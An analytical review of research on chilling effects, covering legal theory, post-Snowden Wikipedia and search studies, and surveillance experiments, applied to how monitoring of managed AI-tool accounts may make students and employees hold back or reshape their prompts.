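The term "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces it to a 1951 article by Paul Freund and to Supreme Court decisions of the 1950s and 1960s. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan objected to an Alabama libel law that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. He wrote that people with true things to say might keep quiet because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

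### What counts and what doesn't

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity, or settle for a more cautious version of it, because they believe someone is or may be watching and don't know what the consequences will be.

A chilling effect can occur without any actual monitoring because it depends on what people believe. A student who thinks that tutors read every prompt may hold back even at a university where nobody opens the logs. If the student wrongly thinks the logs are private, they will type freely even while a reviewer is reading them. An institution that rarely looks at conversations therefore does little to reduce the chilling effect unless people know this and believe it.

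The uncertainty matters because people guess at what they have not been told. A notice that staff "may review" conversations does not tell users whether staff will do so, what would catch their attention or what they would do about it. A cautious user may assume the worst on all three.

As Penney explains, a chilling effect differs from deterrence in that the discouraged conduct is lawful. That test is not quite enough inside an institution, because institutions write their own rules. If an employer forbade staff to criticise managers in the company's AI tool, every complaint they held back would technically count as successful deterrence. Since an institution could reclassify any chilling effect this way, it makes more sense to ask whether the rule is legitimate.

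Ordinary discretion differs from both chilling and deterrence because the person would have held back even if they had been sure that nobody was looking. A doctor who would never type gossip about a colleague into any tool, for example, hasn't lost anything to monitoring.

That test is harder to apply when the pressure is social. In *Book review*, Chen (2026) compares chilling effects to a crowded bus stop, where no law requires a queue but people form one because anyone who cuts in may be scolded. If every concession to other people's expectations counted as a chilling effect, the term would cover most good manners. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book on chilling effects, Penney (2025) answers that they involve much stronger threats than the disapproval of peers, such as persistent surveillance by governments and large companies. An employer that stores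 prompts is closer to these threats than to the bus queue, because it controls people's pay and promotion.

People may also move the same conduct somewhere else. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney illustrates the instinct behind chilling effects with an airline passenger who notices someone reading over their shoulder and changes seats. But the passenger is still reading. Likewise, an employee who takes a question from a managed account to a personal one still asks it. The move may cause problems, especially if confidential data goes with it, but treating every prompt missing from the institution's logs as a question never asked would overstate the chilling effect.

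### Why people hold back

The oldest full account of chilling effects is a 1978 article by Frederick Schauer, an American scholar of free speech. According to Penney, Schauer attributes these effects to fear of legal error. Courts make mistakes, laws are vague and defending oneself is expensive, so a sensible person may avoid lawful conduct that a court could mistake for unlawful conduct. Schauer used "benign deterrence" for discouraging actual wrongdoers and "chilling" for discouraging lawful conduct.

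Schauer regarded all this as a branch of decision theory, and the reasoning fits in one line. Let *B* be what an honest user gains by asking a question, *p* the chance that somebody mistakes it for misuse and acts on the mistake, and *L* the loss if that happens, including the trouble of clearing one's name. The user keeps quiet when

*pL* > *B*.

A student who could find the answer in a textbook in 20 minutes gains little from asking the AI tool, so *B* is small. If *L* is a police interview, even a tiny chance *p* of being wrongly flagged may be enough to put the student off. Someone planning misuse makes the same calculation with *q*, the chance of getting caught. Monitoring deters misuse with little chilling effect when *q* is far larger than *p*. If a classifier flags chemistry students at almost the same rate as bomb-makers, *p* is close to *q*, and honest users have nearly as much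 reason to hold back as people planning misuse.

Penney thinks people don't reason like this. He cites research on criminal punishment, which finds that people rarely know the law or weigh its penalties, and that deterrence has "modest to negligible" effects. That research may not apply well to managed accounts, where a notice can show people the rule each time they sign in. Prompt emails deterred the hospital employees who had been snooping in patients' records.

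Penney also argues that Schauer can't explain why people read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism after Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, because reading them was legal and no arrests for it had been reported. This seems hasty, because Schauer's main point is that people fear punishment for things that are legal, and Penney himself accepts that police surveillance could chill someone worried about a wrongful accusation.

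Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, widened the account in articles of 2006 and 2007. According to Penney, Solove added the fear of privacy harm: that embarrassing information will get out, that a thief will misuse it, or that an innocent interest will put someone on a watch list. Solove also stressed what might happen to stored information later. He compared the subject of a large database to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who tries in vain to learn what is in the secret file about him. This kind of harm can occur even when the record is accurate, if someone who would misuse it gets access.

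Neil Richards, another privacy scholar, is known for the idea of intellectual privacy, the freedom to read, think and talk with confidants without being watched. Penney places Richards in the same tradition as Solove, but Solove is mostly concerned with what someone might do with the record, while Richards thinks the loss begins when a person can no longer try out an idea alone. The legal scholar Julie Cohen similarly argues that monitoring every false start will push people towards the bland and the mainstream. This applies especially to AI tools, because people use them for the half-formed questions and bad first drafts that they would once have kept in their heads.

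Penney theorizes that a chilling effect is a form of conformity, in which people who are unsure how to act look for the norm and follow it. He draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move. People gave varying answers when alone, but in groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a shared figure and kept to it when they were alone again. In the same way, someone unsure how a watcher will view a prompt writes what they think the watcher expects.

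In his book, Penney names four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power and authority of whoever is watching. A warning about an employee's own prompt should therefore chill more than a general policy, and a warning from an employer should chill more than one from a stranger. Penney adds that people can be chilled without knowing it, and stresses that the effect is "productive" as well as repressive, because people keep speaking but say safer things.

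The theory covers cases that fear of punishment does not, but it can be hard to disprove. Penney holds that conformity may silence people in one setting and make them more extreme in another, depending on the group's norm. Unless a researcher establishes the norm beforehand, almost any change in behaviour will seem to confirm the theory.

Suppose a university's AI tool now opens with the notice "Staff may review conversations to detect misuse." The four accounts lead to different expectations.

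| Account | What the user is wary of | What changes after the notice | What would reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schauer | A mistaken accusation | Fewer questions close to the line between permitted and forbidden | Clear rules, few errors, a fair hearing |
| Solove | Exposure or later misuse of the record | Fewer personal details, even on topics far from any rule | Short retention, few readers, firm limits on reuse |
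| Richards | Having a reader at all | Less exploring and fewer unfinished thoughts | A space that nobody monitors |
| Penney | Departing from what the university expects | About as many prompts, but safer ones | Less observation, less uncertainty |

On Penney's account, the notice has two opposite effects. It reminds people that someone may be watching, which should strengthen conformity. But a precise notice would also remove some of the uncertainty, and Penney suggests that openness about data use may reduce chilling effects for that reason. A notice that gave the grounds for review, the reviewers and the date of deletion would probably chill less than the vague sentence above. It is harder to predict whether it would chill less than no notice at all.

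### Four people who don't press Enter

A chemistry student with coursework on explosives starts to ask the university's AI tool why certain compounds are unstable, then deletes the question because she fears a classifier might flag her as a bomb-maker. This is a chilling effect, and Schauer's fear of error explains it well. If she asks her lecturer instead, she has only taken the question elsewhere. If she asks the tool but begins with her module code and a promise that the question is for class, she is shaping her words for a watcher, as Penney would expect. If she had wanted instructions for building a bomb, which her coursework doesn't require, and held back for fear of getting caught, she would have been deterred from misuse.

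A nurse wants to ask the hospital's tool whether months of low mood sound like depression, but stops for fear that a manager will find out and doubt their fitness to work. The nurse is worried that the log would be accurate, so Solove and Richards explain this case better than Schauer, whose account depends on the risk of error. If the hospital allows occasional personal questions, this is a chilling effect. If it reserves the tool for work, the nurse is complying with a reasonable rule and can use a phone at home. But even under that rule, a monitoring notice that makes the nurse too nervous to ask anyone has prevented a legitimate search for help.

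An employee who uses the company's tool to draft a complaint against a manager may fear retaliation, because the company stores the draft and also employs the manager. The employee might abandon the complaint, or finish it but replace "bullying" with "communication difficulties". Both are chilling effects, but the softened complaint would be very hard to detect because it would look like a normal prompt in the log. Penney's theory is most useful here, since the other accounts are mostly about what people leave unsaid.

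A hospital clerk wants a summary of some patient files and considers pasting them into a chatbot that the hospital has not approved for patient data. The clerk remembers that security software may detect the paste and decides against it.

Only the clerk's case is plain deterrence. The clerk gives up only what the rule forbids, the rule protects patients who have no say, and the clerk knows this. The only legitimate thing lost is some convenience. If the clerk had refrained out of respect for the patients, monitoring would not have been the cause. If the clerk had become so nervous that they stopped using the hospital's approved tool even to tidy up a staff rota, monitoring would also have had a chilling effect.

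A hospital that saw fewer flags after it introduced monitoring could not tell from the number alone whether it had deterred a clerk from misusing the tool, discouraged a nurse from using it legitimately, or led both to use their phones instead.

### "Honest users have nothing to fear"

Many people would say that the student, the nurse and the employee have nothing to worry about. They would argue that monitoring causes trouble only for people who misuse the tool, that honest people know what misuse is, that the institution will use the logs only to catch misuse, and that anything a person wants to keep from the institution is probably something they shouldn't be doing. On this view, honest users have no reason to hold back, and those who do have only themselves to blame. The Supreme Court reasoned somewhat similarly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when it refused to let people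 sue over the chilling effects of government surveillance. Penney recounts that the Court called these effects "self-inflicted injuries" and found them too speculative.

Monitoring can cause trouble for people who haven't misused anything, because classifiers produce false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations, an honest person who has 100 conversations a year should expect about two flags. A good, trained reviewer will usually dismiss them, but by then a stranger has read the conversations, and not every institution has a good reviewer. Photography students in Lawrence, Kansas, had to show school officials that their coursework didn't contain nudity.

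Honest people also don't always know what will count against them, especially when an institution looks for signs of danger as well as broken rules. The nurse broke no rule by asking about depression but could still trigger a self-harm flag. The chemistry student might read the whole acceptable use policy without learning which words trigger the classifier. Publishing those words would help people evade it, so the institution has a reason not to.

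People who promise to use logs only to detect misuse may be unable to keep that promise. A lawsuit can suspend deletion, a new manager can find a new use for old records, and a provider can change its terms. Solove's worry about later reuse therefore applies even to someone who trusts everyone now in charge. An employee drafting a complaint has to consider who will be able to search the log in two years, when the dispute may have reached a tribunal.

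The last claim, that people hide only what they shouldn't be doing, is the weakest. The nurse has done nothing wrong but still has something to hide, as do people who are pregnant, looking for another job or thinking of changing religion. Penney cites a 2007 article by Solove on the "nothing to hide" argument for the point that society also loses when individuals don't exercise their rights. For example, if employees are afraid to draft complaints about a bullying manager, their colleagues have to keep working for that manager.

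The argument does hold for much ordinary use. Someone who asks only for spreadsheet formulas has little to fear from a person reading their prompts. The replies to the argument show that an honest person's fear can be reasonable, but not that many honest people feel it or that those who do behave differently.

### What the sceptics get right

Some restraint is welcome even when the conduct is lawful. It is arguably good, for example, if an employee remembers the log and deletes a cruel but legal joke about a colleague. Penney accepts that chilling effects can be good or bad, and he suggests some rough criteria for judging them. They are worse when they have a greater impact, come from mass surveillance, fall on marginalised people, or originate with an unaccountable company rather than a democratic law.

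Scanning everybody's prompts looks bad by those criteria, but the criteria can conflict. Penney prefers tailored measures to mass ones, yet he also finds that a threat chills more the more personal it is. Watching only an employee under suspicion would therefore be more tailored, but it would chill that employee more. It is probably sensible to consider both how many people a measure affects and how badly it affects them. Penney's list, which he describes as only a thin foundation, doesn't explain how to do that.

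Sceptics also question the evidence, because people who say that monitoring frightens them may not change their behaviour. Research on what the economist Alessandro Acquisti calls the "privacy paradox" shows that people say they care about privacy and then give it up for small rewards, although Penney notes that Acquisti has also found people acting to protect privacy they already had. Even surveys about behaviour record only what people say they did. In one that Penney cites, 42 per cent of American social media users reported changing how they used Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.

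The American law professors Eric Posner and David Sklansky have pressed this objection hardest. After the Snowden revelations, Posner asked for any sign that Americans had become less politically active during 12 years of expanding surveillance, and said that all the evidence suggested the opposite. Sklansky observed that employees had kept sending emails even though their employers monitored them. Penney replies that both are looking for silence, when people are more likely to keep speaking but more cautiously.

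Penney is right that a count of emails can't settle whether there is a chilling effect, because the employee who wrote "communication difficulties" still sent a complaint. But his reply also means that those who believe in the effect must prove it. If chilled people keep writing, and may not even know they are chilled, neither usage figures nor surveys will reliably reveal the effect. Researchers would have to compare what similar people write with and without monitoring, and find out whether people took the missing questions to another tool or didn't ask them at all.

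## How people behave when they know they are watched

The nearest thing to such a comparison came about by accident in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's collection of internet traffic. The surveillance was already under way, but most people learned of it only then, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after they knew.

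### Wikipedia after Snowden

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". The articles, which were legal to view, drew more than 81 million views in that time.

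Average views fell by about a fifth after June 2013, from 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million. That alone proves little, because interest in the articles might have been declining anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before an event and then checks whether the numbers jumped or changed direction when it happened. The model is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dP* + error,

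where *Y* is the number of views in a month and *t* counts the months from the start of the study. *D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and *P* counts the months since then. The starting level is *a*, the existing trend is *b*, the sudden jump is *c* and the change in trend is *d*. If the revelations frightened readers away, *c* should be negative. If the effect kept growing, *d* should be negative too.

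The method can't separate an event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, and interest in terrorism follows the news. The article on Hamas normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. With that article included, total views fell by more than 30 per cent in June 2013, but the trend afterwards didn't differ significantly from the one before. Without it, they fell by just under 25 per cent and then kept falling by about 26,000 a month, after growing by 41,000 a month before June.

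Penney had good reason to remove the article, since war explains its two peaks far better than surveillance does. The immediate fall appears with or without it, but the evidence that the effect lasted depends on leaving out this one article of the 48.

Penney also compared the terrorism articles with others that should not worry a reader. For this comparison, he kept only the 30 terrorism articles on the most sensitive topics, as rated by 415 people recruited online.

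| Articles | Number | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive topics | 30 | −26% | Growth turned into decline |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 23 | −19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 34 | −2%, not significant | No significant change |
| English Wikipedia as a whole | All | −15% | Growth continued |

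Because there was also a drop across the whole of Wikipedia, perhaps ten or eleven percentage points of the fall were specific to terrorism. The comparison with security agencies is weaker than it looks, because falls of 26 and 19 per cent are not far apart, even if only the larger is statistically significant (too large to attribute easily to chance). When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous one, the falls became 25 and 7 per cent, a more convincing gap.

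The news remains a rival explanation. Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, and two men murdered a soldier, Lee Rigby, in a London street on 22 May. Both attacks probably led people to read articles about terrorism just before Snowden's leaks, so part of June's fall may be curiosity returning to normal. A comparison with articles about bridges and ports can't rule this out, because the attacks would hardly have increased their readership. A long decline over the following year would be harder to explain this way, but that result depends on leaving out the article on Hamas.

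The 415 raters also said how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint, so the average rater leaned slightly towards reading the article anyway, although Penney takes the result as a sign of avoidance. The average would still fit the traffic figures if most readers kept reading and a minority stayed away.

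In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney later called the evidence "clear and compelling" and wrote that the threat of surveillance had chilled tens of millions of people. The original article more cautiously describes the results as consistent with a chilling effect, and its data count page views, not people. Views fell by about 700,000 in the first month, which can't by itself show that tens of millions of people were chilled.

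A later study by Penney and others, cited in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that views of Wikipedia articles about period-tracking apps fell after the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion decision. News about terrorism can't explain that fall.

### Google searches, and where they went

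Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to other searches, to study the same shock. Their data covered 41 countries and more than 520,000 observations, according to a summary in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* by Festic, Büchi and colleagues. Marthews and Tucker compared neutral terms with terms that might get a person into trouble with the government and with terms that were only personal or embarrassing. Searches for both sensitive kinds fell. Penney puts the fall for privacy-sensitive terms at 5 per cent, about half the Wikipedia drop after adjusting for that site's general decline.

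The fall in personal searches fits a fear of exposure better than a fear of punishment, because the NSA was unlikely to prosecute anyone for an embarrassing question.

The main weakness is that relative popularity doesn't show who stopped searching or whether they searched elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues (2020), whose study Festic and colleagues also summarise, applied an interrupted time series analysis to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, and found a strong rise in its traffic from June 2013. Some people probably responded to the revelations by moving their searches there instead of giving them up.

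### What a reminder does

A randomised experiment avoids confounding from news events, because all participants live through the same events and only chance decides who is told about surveillance. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group read that the government might be able to see what people do online, another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a third read only ordinary instructions.

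The survey then asked all three groups whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified (half saw the official phrase "Special Military Operation" instead). They could choose "prefer not to answer", and about 30 per cent did so without a reminder of surveillance. The reminder raised that share by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, which suggests that people were avoiding political risk rather than losing patience with the survey.

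The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people may feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, or that the assurance was a weaker message than the warning. Respondents may also not have believed it, since Kazakhstan's government had made people install a certificate in 2019 that could decrypt their web traffic, and a line of text in a survey offers little reassurance after that. The result suggests that institutions will struggle to undo a chilling effect with a reassuring sentence, although a trusted university might do better than an unknown pollster in an autocracy.

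The experiment measured refusals to answer survey questions, which are very different from silence among friends or colleagues. Karpa recruited through social media advertisements, and the most frightened people may never have clicked on one. The 3.3 points are also only the effect of one more reminder on people who already lived under surveillance. Nearly a third of respondents refused such questions even without a mention of the government, so the total effect of being watched could be much larger.

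Experiments in democracies have mostly relied on what people say they would do, which is a weakness. Elizabeth Stoycheff found in 2016 that Americans who believed the government was watching were less willing to speak up online when they thought most people disagreed with them. She concluded that surveillance can contribute to "the silencing of minority views" (quoted in Social Science Space, 2016). In a later experiment with 540 Americans, summarised by Festic and colleagues, Stoycheff showed people a website with a notice about either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices upset people, but only the one about tracking produced chilling effects.

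Information about data collection doesn't always have this effect. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), also in that summary, taught some of 500 mostly female Austrian students how data collection works or how to protect their privacy. Neither lesson significantly changed their behaviour, and those who had learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. A factual explanation in a monitoring notice may therefore affect people quite differently from a menacing reminder.

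### Six weeks in Switzerland

In the most thorough experiment, Festic and colleagues sent 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users a short news article on a sensitive topic every three days in the autumn of 2023, for a total of 19 articles. Each time, each participant had a 70 per cent chance of receiving a version about data collection and a notice on how the study would use their data. Otherwise they received a version of the article and the notice that didn't mention data collection. For example, one article reported new abortion bans in American states, while the data-collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that someone would use the data against them. Participants thought the study was about online news.

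Each person received both kinds of article, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to each. On a five-point scale, people were on average 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic after reading about data collection. This is equivalent to one person in six dropping by one point. They were also less likely to be comfortable searching for information or answering a personal question. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of being comfortable, the article would have reduced that chance to about 47 per cent for searching and 43 per cent for answering.

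The effects are small, but the article about data collection only slightly increased people's sense of being watched. On another five-point scale, that sense averaged 3.77 after the article and 3.69 after an ordinary one, so even people who read the ordinary article felt watched. In focus groups afterwards, some participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it.

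The articles themselves make the effect harder to interpret. A story about women deleting their apps makes surveillance more noticeable, but it also gives readers a specific reason to think the topic is dangerous, and they then have to decide whether to discuss it. Some of the effect may be sensible caution about a newly discovered risk. Most of the outcomes were also feelings of comfort, although for searching, participants had to look something up and paste in a link.

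Daoust-Braun and colleagues then analysed a survey of 898 people who had taken part in the experiment. Respondents rated how often the possibility of surveillance stopped them from doing various things online, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 2.44 for looking up a sensitive topic, 3.04 for expressing an opinion and 3.19 for sharing personal information. People who noticed surveillance more often in daily life also held back more, but the link was weak, and a single survey can't show that noticing surveillance came first. Respondents also read in the question that surveillance deters some users, which may have prompted them to agree.

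The difference between searching and sharing matters for AI tools because users often do both in one prompt. A web search for "reduced hours medical treatment" reveals less than the payroll officer's letter to her manager. If the Swiss pattern holds, people are likely to be more reluctant to write such a letter than to make the search.

Daoust-Braun and colleagues remark in passing in their introduction that the effects found in this field "tend to be small". The research they cite includes a longitudinal study by Meier and Masur (2026) of what happens to people's attitudes and behaviour when events draw attention to data collection. The remark is not the result of a systematic review, but it fits the experiments here.

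Surveys that ask people about themselves give much larger numbers. Over 70 per cent of Swiss internet users say they hold back online at least occasionally, according to national survey results that Daoust-Braun and colleagues cite. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the survey figure includes people who hold back only now and then, while the experiments measured how much one more reminder added to people's existing caution. Neither compares people under surveillance with people free of it, who would be hard to find among ordinary internet users.

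### Watching people work

Research on electronic monitoring at work is closer to the situation of someone with a managed account, but it mostly measures output and stress. A meta-analysis of 94 samples and more than 23,000 people by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that monitored people felt more stress, whatever form the monitoring took. Attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less intrusively.

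This is a problem for an employer who hopes that logging everything will make staff work harder. It is less relevant to AI logs kept to catch misuse, because they could prevent a serious data leak without raising output. Performance measures would also miss most chilling effects, since an employee who drops a complaint about a manager can still process the usual number of invoices.

### From the NSA to the manager

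People who read about dirty bombs on Wikipedia in 2013 were anonymous to almost everyone and had little reason to think that an intelligence agency would notice them. By contrast, the institution that manages a student's or employee's account has their name on the log, can discipline them, and may include people they see every day. In Schauer's terms, a mistaken accusation is probably both more likely and more harmful for them. The chilling effect is therefore likely to be stronger than in the Wikipedia study.

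People might keep using a monitored tool as usual because they need it for their work. When Daoust-Braun and colleagues tested a similar idea in a survey, the link between noticing surveillance and holding back was no weaker among people who felt a strong need to search, speak or share online, or who thought others expected it of them. But nearly everyone in the sample felt a strong need to search and hardly anyone felt a strong need to share, so a modest difference would have been easy to miss.

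Trust could reduce the effect. The Swiss participants spoke more freely to a university they trusted. Some employees trust their employer far more than they trust the NSA, though others have good reason to trust their employer less. Who is watching also seems to affect the kind of caution people show, as well as the amount. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) found that reactions to surveillance by companies and by governments overlap only in part. Reactions to monitoring by a head teacher or a line manager probably don't match either exactly.

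### What a small average can hide

Suppose 1,000 hospital employees each ask the hospital's AI tool ten personal questions a year. A new monitoring notice frightens 30 of them into asking none, and the rest carry on as before. The total falls by 3 per cent, from 10,000 questions to 9,700. An administrator would probably attribute such a small drop to holidays, even though 30 people have lost a source of help.

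In the experiments, the reminder affected some people more than others. In Kazakhstan, it raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 points among those who didn't. Karpa thinks the better informed had a clearer idea of which answers were dangerous. But people who didn't follow foreign media refused more often overall, and they may already have been refusing so often that a reminder could add few refusals. In Switzerland, Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect on sharing opinions ranged from a fall of about half a point for some people to a slight rise for others, who seem to have become more defiant.

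It is hard to predict who will be affected most. Festic and colleagues found no consistent sign that reading articles about data collection affected women, older people or the less educated more than others. Women were 0.36 points less comfortable sharing opinions to begin with, a gap twice the size of the articles' effect. Age and sex may matter less than what a person has to hide at the time. A nurse who has had months of low mood has more to fear from a log than a colleague of the same age and background who feels fine, but may have nothing to fear from it next year.

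A study reported in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) found that women and younger internet users were less willing to contest a legal threat they believed was wrong, for example by hiring a lawyer or writing back. If junior employees and pupils are similarly less willing to contest a false accusation, they would have more reason than a senior manager to avoid any prompt that might lead to one.

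But having more to fear doesn't always make people quieter. Mak and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in the summary by Festic and colleagues, surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong around the introduction of the national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but the researchers found no direct chilling effect on what people expressed on Facebook. Those with more fear managed their privacy more carefully and went on to engage more in politics. Similarly, employees with the most to fear might keep asking their questions but switch to their own phones.

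## How being observed changes the use of AI tools

Most of the studies described so far concern searches, web pages and survey answers. A few recent ones concern AI tools, and the strongest is a field experiment with paid workers.

### An evaluator who sees how often people follow the AI

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort blurred images. For each of 50 images, a worker chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the AI disagreed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and a human resources specialist would help choose 30 per cent of the workers to return at double the pay.

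Chance decided what the specialist would see, and Almog told the workers which condition applied to them:

- **Private:** the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- **Public:** the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- **Public with reassurance:** the specialist saw both figures, and the worker learned that the specialist already knew all candidates had a strong record on Upwork.

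In every condition, the workers also knew that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task with the same AI's help. It was therefore in their interest to take good advice.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5 per cent of images in the private condition and 26.2 per cent in the two public conditions combined. These figures include many images on which the AI already agreed with the worker. Where it disagreed, the share of workers who switched fell from 64 per cent in private to 56 per cent in public. Accuracy fell from 79.1 per cent in private to 76.4 per cent in public.

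The observed workers seem to have spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers also became no better at spotting bad advice. Almog simulated workers in the private condition rejecting a random 14 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points in the simulation, almost the same as the observed workers' gain of 20.3 points, so the observed workers' extra rejections served them about as well as random ones would have.

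Almog explains the choice with a simple model. Let *w* be the worker's confidence in their own answer, *k* the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* the penalty that the worker expects for following the AI, measured in accuracy. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when *w* is below *k*. One who expects a penalty switches only when

*w* < *k* − *λ*.

A later part of the experiment suggests how large *λ* might be. Almog asked 93 returning workers from the public conditions to score other workers' profiles from 0 to 100, and paid them partly according to how well their eventual partner performed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36 points. If the specialist applied the same penalty and *k* was 0.85, a worker would get the best score by switching only when less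 than 49 per cent confident. A worker who was 70 per cent confident would therefore score higher by ignoring the AI's advice, even though taking it would make them more accurate.

The workers' fear therefore had some basis, at least in how their peers judged them. The peers may have reasoned that someone who gets 80 per cent right with little help is more skilled than someone who needs a lot of help to get the same score. But the peers' bonus depended on how accurate their partner was with the AI's help, so the penalty was probably too harsh.

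As in the Kazakhstan experiment, reassurance did not undo the effect of being observed. Observed workers who received it switched 4.6 percentage points less often than workers in the private condition, while those who didn't receive it switched 4.0 points less often. The difference between the two observed groups could easily be due to chance. Many workers who received the reassurance said in a questionnaire that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

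Almog also tested what workers feared their use of the AI would reveal. After the task, each worker chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would include a sentence praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. In the private condition, 11.9 per cent chose confidence, compared with 25.8 per cent in the public conditions, where Almog told workers that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups.

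Workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of themselves. Almog had reminded those in the public conditions that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, and this reminder may have created some of the worry the experiment was meant to measure. But it didn't suggest which of the three sentences to choose, so the shift towards confidence is still informative.

All this fits the definition of a chilling effect, because using the AI was permitted and was part of the job. Very little information was enough to cause it, since the specialist saw only a percentage and none of what people typed. If heads of department at the University of Colorado Boulder could see the university's ranking of ChatGPT users by message volume, staff might change how they used the tool even if nobody opened a chat.

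People who know they are being observed wouldn't necessarily use an AI tool less. According to Almog's model, people who expect a reward for relying on AI will follow it too often, which makes them less accurate. An employer that judged staff by how much they used its AI tool might get a lot of pointless prompts.

The experiment can't show what happens when an institution scans free-form conversations for misuse. The workers typed no personal questions, and the specialist was looking for good workers, not threats or data leaks. A nurse who wants to ask about depression has more at stake than a worker who might appear unsure about a blurred picture. Pay wasn't the only thing that mattered, though. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people followed the AI less when others could see their choices, even though those observers' opinions couldn't affect their earnings.

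### People who can open each other's chats

Research on shared accounts is closer to the nurse's situation because it concerns real conversations. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an account for an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people who did so. OpenAI's terms prohibit such sharing. Most shared with family, friends or colleagues, typically to save money. Everyone on an account could see the titles of everyone else's chats and open the chats.

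Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to reading other people's conversations, out of curiosity, to learn how to write better prompts or to check on a younger sibling. One mother read what her child had written after a scolding and wished she hadn't. Reading other people's chats also reminded users that others could read theirs.

Some people held back before they typed. One interviewee wrote to ChatGPT in more formal and polite language because the other users could see every word. Another considered asking it to tell their fortune from their date of birth but decided against it. Others typed what they wanted and deleted it afterwards, or used a temporary chat that left no history. Some opened separate free accounts for their private questions.

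Other people wrote their chats with readers in mind. One interviewee hoped that people who saw the chats would benefit from them. A team leader whose company shared one account sometimes polished her English when she asked ChatGPT for conversation practice, because colleagues might read it. She monitored how the team used the account but also deleted her own chats, fearing that some colleagues would think she did nothing but work and others would be surprised at what she didn't know. She mostly used her own free account for personal matters.

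Penney's theory of conformity explains this behaviour better than fear of punishment does. The team leader had done nothing wrong and had some authority. She kept writing prompts but shaped them for the people who might see them. An administrator who looked only at the shared account would have seen a diligent employee who wrote good English and never mentioned her private life.

Several people found it easier to share with strangers than with people they knew. One turned down an offer from three friends and joined a group through a commercial sharing service because being seen by friends felt more embarrassing. This supports the idea that being watched by a manager or tutor may inhibit people more than being watched by a distant intelligence agency, even if the agency is far more powerful.

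Song and colleagues found their first participants through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and many of the others through referrals, so the study can't show how common any of this is. It also had no comparison group of people with private accounts. One interviewee who avoided personal questions said they would probably hold back even on an account they didn't share, which is ordinary discretion rather than an effect of being watched. Co-users also differ from administrators because they appear in the sidebar every day, while an administrator with access to the logs is easy to forget, and because co-users usually can't discipline anyone. People who share an account can also delete a chat and expect it to disappear from the others' view, whereas an institution may still have a copy of a chat deleted from a managed account.

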